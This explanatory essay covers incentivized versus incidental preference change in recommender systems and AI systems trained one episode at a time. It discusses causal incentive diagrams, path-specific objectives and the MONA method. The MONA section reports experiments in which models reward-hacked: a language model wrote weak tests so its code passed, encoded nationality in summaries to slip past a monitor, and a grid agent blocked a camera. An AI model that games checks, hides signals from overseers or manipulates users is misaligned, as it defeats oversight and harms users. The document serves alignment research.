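# Preference change as an aim and as a side effect in AI systems optimized one episode at a time

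## How a system can change its users without aiming to

A recommender system is software that picks what each person sees next, such as posts in a social media feed, videos, or stories on a news site. Its operator usually trains it on how people respond. Those responses depend on people's tastes, which depend to some degree on what the system has already shown them. A chatbot that people rate and return to is in a similar feedback loop.

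An operator can train such a system to get as many responses as possible over weeks and months. The danger is that the system could get more clicks next month by changing what people will click on. A standard proposal is to train for the current response only. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes this as making the system near-sighted. The reasoning is that opinions and tastes change slowly, so a short stretch of interaction would not reveal the change, and training could not find ways to exploit it. People disagree about how much safer this is, and much of the dispute comes from confusing whether a system has an incentive to change people with whether it actually changes them.

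### The parts of a news feed

A news app might show one story at the top of the screen each time a reader opens it, and the reader either clicks on the story or ignores it. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing a story based on what it has recorded about the reader. *Reward* is the number the system is trained to increase, here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is the period over which reward is added up, here a single visit. For a chatbot, it might be one reply or one conversation. The *horizon* is how far ahead the optimization counts rewards. Per-episode optimization counts only reward from the current episode, and a policy that is best by that standard is called *myopic*.

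Large commercial feeds contain something close to this per-visit score. When someone opens the For You timeline on X, as Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe it, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, machine-learning models predict how the user will engage with each one, filters drop the stale and unsafe ones, and a last stage mixes in advertisements. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the formula that orders the posts:

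$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and $w_k$ is the weight X gives it. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. X kept the additive form when it released its code again in January 2026, and that August it published weights that lowered the reply to 5.0. The reactions Li and Gao list (replies, reposts, likes, profile clicks, video views, negative feedback) are all reactions to the post being scored, and the formula has no term for how the post affects the user's reactions next week.

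This doesn't prove that X as a whole operates on a short horizon. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live code depends on models, services, label lists or settings missing from the 2025 release, and the ranking components are among the hardest to inspect. A score can also cover only the next time an item is shown, while the people who tune its weights track longer-term outcomes.

### What counts as a preference

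In most of this literature, a preference is what a user would choose. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give a typical formal version in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A vector $u_t$ holds the user's preferences at time $t$, another vector $x$ describes an item, and the product $u_t^T x$ is the value the user gets from engaging with it. The probability that a user picks an item grows with the exponential of that value. A preference shift is a movement of $u_t$ away from some baseline, which has to be stated because people's tastes also change without the recommender's influence. Carroll and colleagues try two baselines, the preferences the user started with and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. For the news app, a cruder definition is enough, in which the preferences are the reader's click probabilities and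 the baseline is those probabilities on day one.

The definition is convenient because a feed can record choices, but it leaves out a lot. Carroll and colleagues concede that their "preferences" stand in for momentary behavior and are poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that other disciplines also study what people say they prefer and what they like or dislike. They add two more kinds of preference. Meta-preferences are preferences about which preferences to have, as when someone clicks on gossip every evening but wishes they didn't want to. Preference-change preferences are about how preferences change. A reader might be glad that an argument changed her mind but resent being worn down to the same opinion by repetition. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should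 Be Used* (2024) similarly distinguishes revealed preferences from considered ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

Researchers have found a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans in their late teens and early twenties who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. They chose these people because a survey had shown they had the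 gap, and dropped four respondents who did not. The interviews therefore help show how people explain the gap to themselves, but not how common it is.

A rise in a click probability therefore means that the reader has become more likely to click. Click data cannot show whether she is better off or would endorse the change.

### Two kinds of story

Suppose the app carries dry news and sensational news. The reader clicks on dry news with probability 0.50, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on sensational news with probability $s$, and each showing raises $s$ by 0.05 until it reaches 1. The system predicts both probabilities correctly.

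If the reader starts at $s = 0.55$, the per-episode system compares 0.55 with 0.50 and shows sensational news. On the next visit it compares 0.60 with 0.50 and shows sensational news again. It never shows dry news, and after nine showings $s$ is 1. A reader who began almost indifferent between the two now clicks on every sensational story she is shown. The system never included the rise in $s$ in its comparisons, and it would have made the same choices if her taste had stayed fixed at 0.55.

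If she starts at $s = 0.45$, the same system shows dry news on every visit. Nothing raises $s$, so it stays at 0.45.

A system that maximizes expected clicks over ten visits would instead show this second reader sensational news every time. That brings 0.45 + 0.50 + ... + 0.90 = 6.75 expected clicks, against 5.00 for dry news throughout. No mixture beats 6.75, since every sensational showing makes the next one worth more. Sensational news brings 0.05 fewer expected clicks than dry news on the first visit, the same number on the second and more from the third onward. The system chooses it only because $s$ rises. If her taste stayed at 0.45, ten sensational showings would bring 4.50 expected clicks, and the system would show dry news. Four visits are enough to favor the sensational plan, which brings 2.10 expected clicks against 2.00, while over three visits the two plans tie at 1.50.

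The per-episode system's good behavior at 0.45 is also fragile. Many learning systems sometimes try an option that does not currently look best to keep their estimates up to date, which engineers call exploration. Two exploratory showings of sensational news raise $s$ from 0.45 to 0.55, and from there the per-episode system pushes $s$ to 1 without further exploration. A week of reading sensational news on another site could have the same effect.

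The steady 0.05 is of course a cartoon, though the direction has some psychology behind it. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, review the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after meeting them more often. In one experiment they cite, people saw pictures of made-up products, and each extra exposure added about 0.2 points to a seven-point rating of attractiveness (about 0.03 if the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was). Their model moves the user's taste $\pi_t$ a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the way toward the item shown, $v_t$:

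$$\pi_{t+1} - \pi_t = \gamma (v_t - \pi_t)$$

Under that rule, the reader would keep moving toward the sensational end, in steps that shrink as she gets closer. Either of two other effects in the same paper might keep her from ever getting near $s = 1$. In operant conditioning, taste moves toward items that were better than expected and away from items that disappointed. In hedonic adaptation, satisfaction returns to a baseline. Curmei and colleagues say that all of their models need empirical validation before anyone applies them to a real system.

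Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Distributional shift is any change over time in the data a learning system encounters, and it is auto-induced when the system's own behavior causes it. A crash predictor trained on summer data encounters a distributional shift when the roads are snowy, but the shift is not auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow. A feed can induce a shift by changing what a given reader clicks on, which is what happens to $s$, or by changing who the readers are, as when an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts people with extreme views and loses moderates. Krueger and colleagues built a toy news feed with both mechanisms, in which showing a topic always raises the user's interest in it. Because the shift is built into both this toy and the two-story feed,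 neither is evidence about how much real readers change. They also stress that such shifts can be welcome, since a collision warning that works will prevent the crashes it predicts and so change its own data for the better.

### Reward now and reward later

The two readers are instances of a pattern that has little to do with news. Take an action that changes a user and compare it with one that leaves the user as she was. Let $D_0$ be the difference the action makes to reward in the current episode. Let $D_F$ be the difference it makes to reward in all later episodes within the longer horizon, with the best available choices from then on. The per-episode system takes the action if

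$$D_0 > 0$$

and the long-horizon system takes it if

$$D_0 + D_F > 0.$$

For the reader at 0.45 with ten visits to come, $D_0$ is −0.05. Showing a sensational item now raises the chance of a click on each of the nine later ones by 0.05, so $D_F$ is 0.45 and the sum is 0.40. For the reader at 0.55, $D_0$ is +0.05 and $D_F$ is again 0.45. If neither is zero, the signs of $D_0$ and $D_F$ can combine in four ways.

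| $D_0$ | $D_0 + D_F$ | Per-episode system | Ten-visit system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | acts | acts | sensational news, reader at $s$ = 0.55 |
| negative | positive | holds back | acts | sensational news, reader at $s$ = 0.45 |
| positive | negative | acts | holds back | a misleading headline that costs trust |
| negative | negative | holds back | holds back | sensational news, reader at $s$ = 0.20 |

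When both quantities are positive, shortening the horizon doesn't change which stories the reader sees, and she still ends at $s = 1$. But the shift is *incentivized* in the ten-visit system, because the rise in $s$ brings in reward that counts toward the objective, and only *incidental* in the per-episode system, where it is a by-product of showing stories that were chosen for other reasons.

A short horizon protects the reader at 0.45 and others like her. In this toy world, ten sensational showings that start from $s$ bring $10s + 2.25$ clicks, which beats the 5.00 from dry news once $s$ is above 0.275. The ten-visit system therefore shows sensational news to everyone who starts between 0.275 and 0.50, and changes their preferences, while the per-episode system shows them dry news. Below 0.275, ten visits are too few to make up for the clicks lost early on, so both systems show dry news.

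Suppose readers click on the misleading headline with probability 0.60, but each showing makes them warier and lowers the click probability of every later story, of whatever kind, by 0.05. At the first of ten visits, $D_0$ is +0.10 and $D_F$ is −0.45, so a ten-visit system shows a different story. The per-episode system shows the headline on every visit and gets 3.75 expected clicks in total, compared with 5.00 from dry news, so the operator loses as well as the reader.

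Krueger and colleagues anticipate this table in an appendix. In their test problem, one action always raises reward at the next step. They call the environment incentive-opposed, incentive-orthogonal or incentive-compatible according to whether that action lowers, does not change or raises current reward. In the terms used above, they keep $D_F$ positive and vary the sign of $D_0$.

Neither rule includes $H$, the harm that the change does to the user. Suppose two readers both start at 0.55 and end at 1. One enjoys the livelier paper. The other becomes anxious, sleeps badly and wishes she had never installed the app, but she clicks just as often. $D_0$ and $D_F$ are the same for both, so either system treats them alike. Harm can affect the reward only indirectly, if the anxious reader clicks less or leaves, and even then it lowers $D_F$, which the per-episode rule does not contain. A longer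 horizon adds future clicks to the calculation, and how well those track a person's welfare varies from case to case.

Carroll and colleagues make the same complaint about engagement metrics in general: a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged. In their simulations, the policy trained for long-run engagement drove users into one region of possible preferences, and the myopic policy produced a much weaker shift of the same type. The finding that preferences shifted even under a myopic objective carries over to real feeds, but the sizes of the shifts should not, because the simulation was set up to reward manipulation.

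### Hiding an incentive and prohibiting a behavior

Krueger and colleagues made this point early, in the first footnote of their paper. They proposed managing a learner's incentives, partly by hiding some of them, which roughly means arranging the training so that the learner behaves as if those incentives were absent. Myopic training is one way to do this. A myopic learner, they write, has no incentive to cause distributional shift, because the shift can improve only future performance. But the footnote adds that removing or hiding an incentive for a behavior differs from prohibiting the behavior, which "may still occur incidentally". The reader at 0.55 illustrates both remarks, since the per-episode system gains nothing from the rise in $s$, yet $s$ still goes to 1.

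Preventing the shift requires a further measure, such as a cap on sensational stories or a penalty in the reward. The penalty can be small, and it does not require a long horizon. If each sensational story shown incurs a penalty of 0.06, then for the reader at 0.55, a sensational story earns 0.49 per episode and dry news earns 0.50. The system therefore shows dry news, which leaves $s$ unchanged, so it makes the same choice on every later visit. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that an operator can optimize their penalized objective either myopically or over a long horizon.

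Krueger and colleagues did not think such a penalty was generally a good idea. In the same footnote, they distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They consider having no incentive often preferable, because good arguments and evidence also change preferences and nobody should want to prevent that. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) agrees, arguing that users in many situations consent to a recommender changing what they like. The 0.06 penalty applies equally to those users and to the anxious reader. By the same arithmetic, it would hold $s$ at 0.55 for someone who had come to like the livelier paper on reflection.

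## The view that removing the incentive removes the main danger

Before an operator can set a penalty of 0.06 for a sensational story, somebody has to decide which changes in a reader are bad, and how bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, think designers should avoid having to make that decision. They call writing down which preferences are desirable an "unenviable task", and would rather have a system with no systematic incentive to manipulate people's preferences than one with an incentive to encourage the right ones.

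Krueger and colleagues reach the same position with a different argument. In principle, a designer could reward or penalize every strategy a news feed might find, including its side effects, but nobody can list them all. Having people score the system's behavior doesn't solve this either, since the system could raise its scores by making those people easier to please. Removing the incentive deals with all such strategies at once. The designer doesn't have to guess whether the feed would have made readers angrier, more gullible or narrower in their tastes, because none of those changes would bring it any reward.

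Holders of this view consider incentivized preference change the main danger because optimization is a kind of search. If shifting users' preferences increases reward, training will tend to find shifts that do so, and better training will find more of them, including some that no designer thought of. Training does not search for shifts that are only by-products. The view therefore depends on two claims: that designers can remove the incentive, and that people mostly withstand influence that nobody aimed at them. Its holders support the first claim with theorems and experiments, but present the second as an assumption.

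### Finding incentives in a diagram

To make "incentive" precise, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use causal influence diagrams. A diagram of this type has a square for the system's decision, diamonds for the quantities that make up its objective (its utility), and circles for everything else. An arrow means that one thing causally affects another, and the arrows never form a loop. For two visits to the news app, the important part is

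$$\text{story today} \to \text{taste tomorrow} \to \text{click tomorrow}$$

together with a direct arrow from today's story to today's click.

Roughly, a system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if it would matter for utility which way its decision pushed $X$, with the decision's other effects left as they are. Write $o$ for what the system observes before it decides, $\mathcal{U}$ for total utility, and $\mathcal{U}_{X(d)}$ for the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$ while everything else followed from the decision the system actually made. The incentive exists if

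$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X(d)} \mid o] \neq 0$$

whichever optimal policy the system follows.

The ten-visit system shows sensational news on every visit to a reader who starts at $s = 0.45$, for an expected 6.75 clicks. If the first story were still sensational but her taste on the second visit were 0.45, as it would be after a dry story, instead of 0.50, expected clicks would fall to 6.30. This drop means the ten-visit system has an instrumental control incentive on her taste. The difference of 0.45 clicks equals $D_F$ because the first sensational story adds to later reward only through her taste.

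Nobody has to do this calculation to rule an incentive out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to $X$ and on to a utility:

$$\text{decision} \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to \text{utility}.$$

"Admits" means that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram would produce the incentive. The incentive is possible but not certain if the path exists, and impossible if it doesn't, so a designer can rule it out without knowing how quickly tastes change or in which direction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion this general can't compare the strength of two incentives, and that it depends on the diagram's arrows being correct. By design, it also excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy changes $X$ in the same way, there is no instrumental control incentive on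 $X$ when no path leads from $X$ to utility.

The paper's example is a recommender whose posts influence a user's opinions, which in turn influence clicks. The paper proposes rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, but the recommender still has a reason to offer posts the user would like. For this to work, the model must predict what the user would have clicked on if earlier posts had not influenced them.

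### Cutting the path at the end of the episode

Per-episode optimization removes the path more simply, without any model of the user. In the ten-visit diagram, tomorrow's click is a diamond. In the per-episode diagram for today's decision, it is an ordinary circle, because it doesn't count toward the objective. The arrow from today's story to tomorrow's taste remains, since the story still changes the reader, but the path no longer leads to any utility. For the reader at 0.45, the per-episode system shows dry news, with an expected 0.50 clicks, and that figure would be the same whatever her taste was tomorrow.

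How much of the incentive is removed depends on where each episode ends. If an episode is a whole conversation with a chatbot and the user rates it at the end, the system can get a better rating by changing the user's opinion early in the conversation. Making each reply its own episode removes the incentive to prepare the user for later replies, but a single reply can still get a better rating by changing the user's beliefs as she reads it.

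The diagram also describes only the objective the designer intended. Krueger and colleagues found that some training methods bring back incentives that a short horizon was supposed to hide, which is a separate difficulty.

### An incentive to preserve preferences

The path criterion also shows why people who hold this view don't reward a system for leaving people as they are. Suppose an operator lets the news app optimize over ten visits and subtracts a penalty for every movement of $s$ away from 0.45. The reader's taste now affects the penalty, which is part of the utility, so the system again has an instrumental control incentive on her taste, this time to steer her so that it stays constant.

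If a friend's recommendation raises $s$ to 0.50, the system would gain by showing the user whatever brings $s$ back down. If a well-argued article would change her mind about sensational journalism, the system would gain by keeping it from her. These cases show what Krueger and colleagues' remark that good arguments should be free to change people means in practice.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt distinguish three aims that are easy to confuse: having no intention to affect something, trying not to influence it, and trying to keep it constant. A system with the last aim would counteract the friend's effect on the reader. A system that only tries not to influence her would leave that effect alone but would still have a reason to withhold the article. Only a system with no intention either way has no reason to withhold it, and it will show her the article if she is likely to click on it.

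This objection mostly doesn't apply to the penalty of 0.06 per sensational story when the system optimizes one visit at a time, because the penalty depends on the story and not on the reader's taste. The earlier objection, that someone had to choose the number, still applies.

### Delicate state

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle (it is hard to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate action on it can easily do harm). They suggest a person's political beliefs as an example.

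They list several sources of subtlety. People may disagree about how to rank the possible outcomes, or it may be unethical to write a ranking into software. Even if a ranking exists, designers may not trust themselves to describe it. Steering is sometimes illegal, as with the market price of an asset, or ruled out by a division of labor, as when a judge applies the law and ignores the political consequences. A reward might also be unenforceable because the system could alter the mechanism that computes it. For preferences, the first two reasons matter most. The news app's reward counts only clicks, yet the ten-visit system still gains by changing $s$, so leaving preferences out of the reward function doesn't help by itself.

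Removing the incentive makes a delicate part of the world safe only if that part is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. The paper compares such a part to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. Removing the incentive suits things like this, which withstand accidents but not attacks. The paper draws a similar distinction in computing. Software that makes people type a full sentence before it deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop a malicious intruder, whereas a secret password helps with both.

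They conjecture that political beliefs are relatively stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. This argument rests on plausibility, and evidence of how people actually drift has to come from elsewhere. They acknowledge that a single bad example can show that something is unstable, but that they see no general way to prove stability, which they describe as an empirical matter of degree. They add that several earlier proposals for removing incentives also assumed stability without acknowledging it.

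### Removing one path and keeping the others

A short horizon removes every path through the future, including ones a designer might want to keep. It gives a feed no reason to earn a reader's loyalty, for instance. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a *path-specific objective*, which keeps the long horizon and removes only the paths that run through the delicate part of the world. The system scores an action $a$ by

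$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\, a}$$

which is the return from taking $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, computed as though the delicate variables $\mathbf{Z}$ had developed as they would have under some default action $\bar a$. The action can still earn credit through everything else it affects.

Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path is always open, but the ice cream melts on the way, so the reward is only 1. A short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can barge the person into the river, which gives no reward itself but clears the short path. A standard agent does this and takes the short path for a total reward of 10. The person's position is the delicate variable, so a path-specific agent evaluates its options as though the person stayed on the path. Barging therefore gains it nothing, and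 it takes the long path for a reward of 1.

The path-specific agent's lower score is intentional, because the reward function is assumed to leave out something that matters. If the designer could express this as a penalty of 11 for barging, the standard agent's behavior would score −1 and the path-specific agent's would still score 1.

The path-specific agent normally takes the long path, but it takes the short one if the person falls into the river for some other reason. The paper also tests a version that acts at random 10 percent of the time and so sometimes barges by accident. After an accident, this agent deliberately takes the short path and collects the 10. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty included. The paper describes this flexibility as desirable in many cases. For the news app, it means that a system that accidentally changes a reader's taste will then serve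 the new taste, just as the per-episode system does.

A simple path-specific version of the ten-visit news app, which evaluates each plan as though the reader's current taste will last, makes the same choices as the per-episode system. When $s$ is 0.45, it shows dry news. When $s$ is 0.55, it values ten sensational stories at 5.50 clicks and ten dry ones at 5.00, so it shows sensational news and $s$ climbs to 1 as before.

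A test of the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, with ten types of user and ten types of article, gave a similar result. There, a selection process periodically replaces the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best. The path-specific versions computed those scores as though users' interests had followed a baseline, such as staying where they began. Over 100 runs, interests drifted less than under ordinary scoring, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on user loyalty, which was deliberately not treated as delicate.

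Interests still drifted, however, even when recommendations were completely random, because the shift is built into the simulation. They drifted faster when the recommender was accurate, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often. This complicates the claim that better training does not strengthen by-products, since in this toy simulation, getting better at the intended task increased the side effect with or without an incentive.

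Path-specific objectives also require more work from the designer than a short horizon does. The designer has to draw the diagram, decide which variables are delicate, and observe those variables at least partly, which is hard when they are beliefs. Beyond a single time step, the designer generally can't determine the path-specific effects from experiments alone and needs a simulator or further assumptions.

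### What a long-horizon recommender learns to do

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated the behavior that removing the incentive is meant to prevent. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase reward. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender exploits its effect on users' opinions to get more reward. They count a trained recommender as tampering if, in some situation, it chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't change preferences.

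Their recommender makes 30 recommendations per episode, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for every click. It never observes a user's opinions directly, only how many items from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked on. Training draws on five kinds of user, who start with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
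|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Showing a partisan user content from the opposite side multiplies the chance that they click on their own side's content by a random factor that averages more than 1, with that chance capped at 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, though they stress that their version is greatly simplified. They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation, and chose its simple, non-deep form because it provably converges toward the best policy. Future rewards count almost fully, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step.

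They then tested the trained policy over 10,000 episodes for each user. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter showing centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing items, despite the low chance of a click. For the second half it mostly showed left-wing items, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it had no way to polarize, content that matched their initial tastes. The same three phases appeared with more extreme users who were not part of the training.

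The middle phase depends on a long horizon. For the strong-left user, a right-wing item brings 0.10 expected clicks and a left-wing item 0.40, so $D_0$ is −0.30. A per-episode system with accurate estimates of these probabilities would always show left-wing items, and the user's preferences would never change, because only opposing content polarizes users in this simulation. The simulation is therefore a favorable case for short horizons. If agreeable content polarized users instead, the polarizing choice would also earn the most immediate clicks, and a short horizon would not prevent polarization.

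Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with a crude policy that makes random recommendations for the first third of an episode and then sticks to the source with the best record. The crude policy earned similar total reward. This suggests that a feed could give up deliberate tampering without losing many clicks, although the comparison is imperfect because some of the random recommendations also polarize users.

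Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans are less optimistic about this approach. A user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations that suited her old interests. An updated model would have to separate such changes from those the recommender caused, which nobody knows how to do well. One direction Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest is to combine several models and use reinforcement learning for all except the one that represents the user's engagement.

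### MONA

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to AI agents that work in many steps. They target multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from a strategy its designer wouldn't want, and getting that return takes at least two of the steps together. Polarizing a user in the second quarter of an episode and collecting the clicks in the second half fits that description. They worry especially about strategies people can't recognize as bad, because nobody can write a penalty for them.

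MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its immediate reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps. MONA chooses each action for

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but the foresight comes from the overseer's judgment instead of from optimization against what happens later. Using the path criterion, the authors prove that a MONA agent has control incentives on the immediate state and on the two rewards for the current step, and none on later states or rewards. An ordinary agent has control incentives on all of them.

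The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. The model was also rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them, so its measured reward was high but its score on a separate set of good tests was low. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its score on the separate tests was higher. The starting point was artificial because the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for training to improve it.

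In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. By design, nationality always predicted the correct answer in the data, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, the summary for a Welsh teacher described her finances favorably, and the summary for an otherwise identical English teacher questioned them. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. Changing the stated nationality greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy but didn't affect the MONA model's. The MONA model also scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

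The third environment was a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, but the fully myopic agent did not. With noise added to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon length gave good performance without the hack.

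None of these experiments measured changes in a person, so they support the view only by analogy. They do show a short horizon preventing an agent from setting up a later payoff that the overseer hadn't noticed. In two of the settings, the agent was a language model.

MONA's limits are especially important for preferences. The method does not prevent single-step hacks, and the MONA paper's example is sycophancy, in which a chatbot matches a user's beliefs instead of giving truthful answers. The paper also offers no guarantee that a myopic agent won't stumble into a longer hack whose first step happens to be rewarded immediately. The reader at 0.55 is a harmless-looking case of this, since each sensational story earns a reward at once and also prepares the reader for the next. In 2025 the paper advised against training the systems of the day with MONA, because people could probably still detect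 and fix reward hacking and the method may reduce performance.

### When the overseer favors changing the user

Under MONA, an overseer judges the long-term effects of the system's actions, and she may have her own reasons for wanting users to change. In the example of the reader at 0.45, the overseer could be an editor at the news app. Dry news has an advantage of 0.05 in immediate clicks. If the editor thinks a taste for sensational news is good for business, and her approval is 0.06 higher for a sensational story than for a dry one, the system shows the sensational story. If her approval stays the same on every visit, $s$ rises just as it did under the ten-visit system.

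Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the approval equals the expected future reward under the best long-run policy, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the long run. They present this as good news about capability, because MONA can then in principle match ordinary training. For the reader at 0.45, such an approval would favor the sensational story by 0.45, which equals $D_F$, and the myopic system would make every choice the ten-visit system makes.

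The theorem about control incentives still holds in this case. The reader's taste tomorrow has no causal path to the system's utility, so the system would earn the same approval today even if that taste failed to rise. The system earns its reward from the editor's forecast that it will rise. A designer who checked only for an instrumental control incentive on future preferences would find none, even though the system was carrying out the editor's deliberate plan to change the reader.

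Defenders of the view can fairly reply that this is a smaller danger than the original one. The editor can approve only of changes she foresees, so the system has no reason to look for subtler ones, and there is a person to hold responsible. This reply is strongest when the approval comes from human judgment and weakens as the approval depends more on measured outcomes, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in the loan setting. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used the result as the approval for the summary. Although the optimization was still myopic, the model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

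They rank ways of producing approval by safety. The safest is for an overseer to ask whether an action would help her complete the task herself. Less safe options include prediction markets and simulations. The least safe is for the overseer to watch the real outcome and feed it back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a published grid-world result and begins to map this range using learned approval signals. A company running a news feed might be tempted to take approval from a model fitted to past data that predicts which stories bring readers back next month. If stories bring readers back partly by changing their tastes, the model's approval will partly reward changing those tastes, even if nobody at the company intended it.

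The user could also be the overseer, as when people rate a chatbot's replies. The control incentive on $r^A$ then becomes an incentive to influence the user's judgment at the moment she gives the rating. The paper notes that, more generally, a MONA agent can still gain by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well.

Approval could also protect users. An editor who expected sensational news to make a particular reader anxious could give it a lower rating, and the harm to the reader, $H$, would then enter the objective through $r^A$. But she would have to judge which changes in the reader are harmful and how much each one matters, and holders of this view wanted to spare designers that task.

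## The view that a preference shift counts whatever caused it

Carroll and colleagues do not think designers can avoid that task. They argue that an operator who chooses a recommender is also choosing how its users' preferences will change. They first made this argument in an extended abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), and developed it in their 2022 paper. The slides for their conference talk show how one group of users, with tastes ranging from dry journalism to sensationalized news, ends up with different preferences under three recommenders (one fixed, one myopic, one trained for the long run). Somebody at the news app's company makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether the reader at $s = 0.55$ gets the per-episode feed or one with only dry news.

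An objective based only on engagement settles this choice without weighing it. Suppose the operator put a price $c$ on each unit of preference change and looked for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$E(\pi) - c\,\Delta(\pi)$$

where $E$ is engagement and $\Delta$ is the amount of change the policy causes. Leaving out the second term is the same as setting $c$ to zero, and at that price the smallest gain in engagement justifies any change in the user. A reader who starts at 0.501 also ends at 1 under the per-episode feed, for an initial advantage of a thousandth of a click. Carroll and colleagues write that the cost of a shift "should not be zero, as current systems assume".

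This argument applies whether or not the system was rewarded for the preference shift. The reader who became anxious and slept badly was harmed just as much as if the rise in $s$ had earned her feed a reward. Removing the incentive may make a harmful change less likely, but a change that still happens does the same damage.

Someone who removes the incentive can defend giving preference shifts almost no weight by assuming that preferences are stable. Carroll and colleagues don't have evidence to the contrary, and acknowledge that nobody has measured how much undesirable influence recommenders exert. They argue that an operator should find out before deployment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares leaving preference change out of the model to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a lender's software will treat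 people equally if it isn't given their race. Such software can still discriminate by using postcodes, just as a feed with no model of preference change still changes preferences.

### A simulated group of users

Carroll and colleagues built a simulation to compare the effects of different recommenders. Each user's taste and each item is a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. The value of an item to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and her taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for the exact opposite. The items are spread evenly around the circle. At each step the recommender offers a mix of items, the user picks one, and her taste may then move.

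Simulated users' preferences shift because of what they expect to see next. They assume that future feeds will resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt tastes that such feeds would satisfy, though they also give weight to the tastes they already have. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

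All the users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Two other regions, around 80 and 270 degrees, attract them because users with those tastes choose less randomly, and a recommender gets more engagement from people who reliably pick what they value. This advantage is larger at 270 degrees than at 80.

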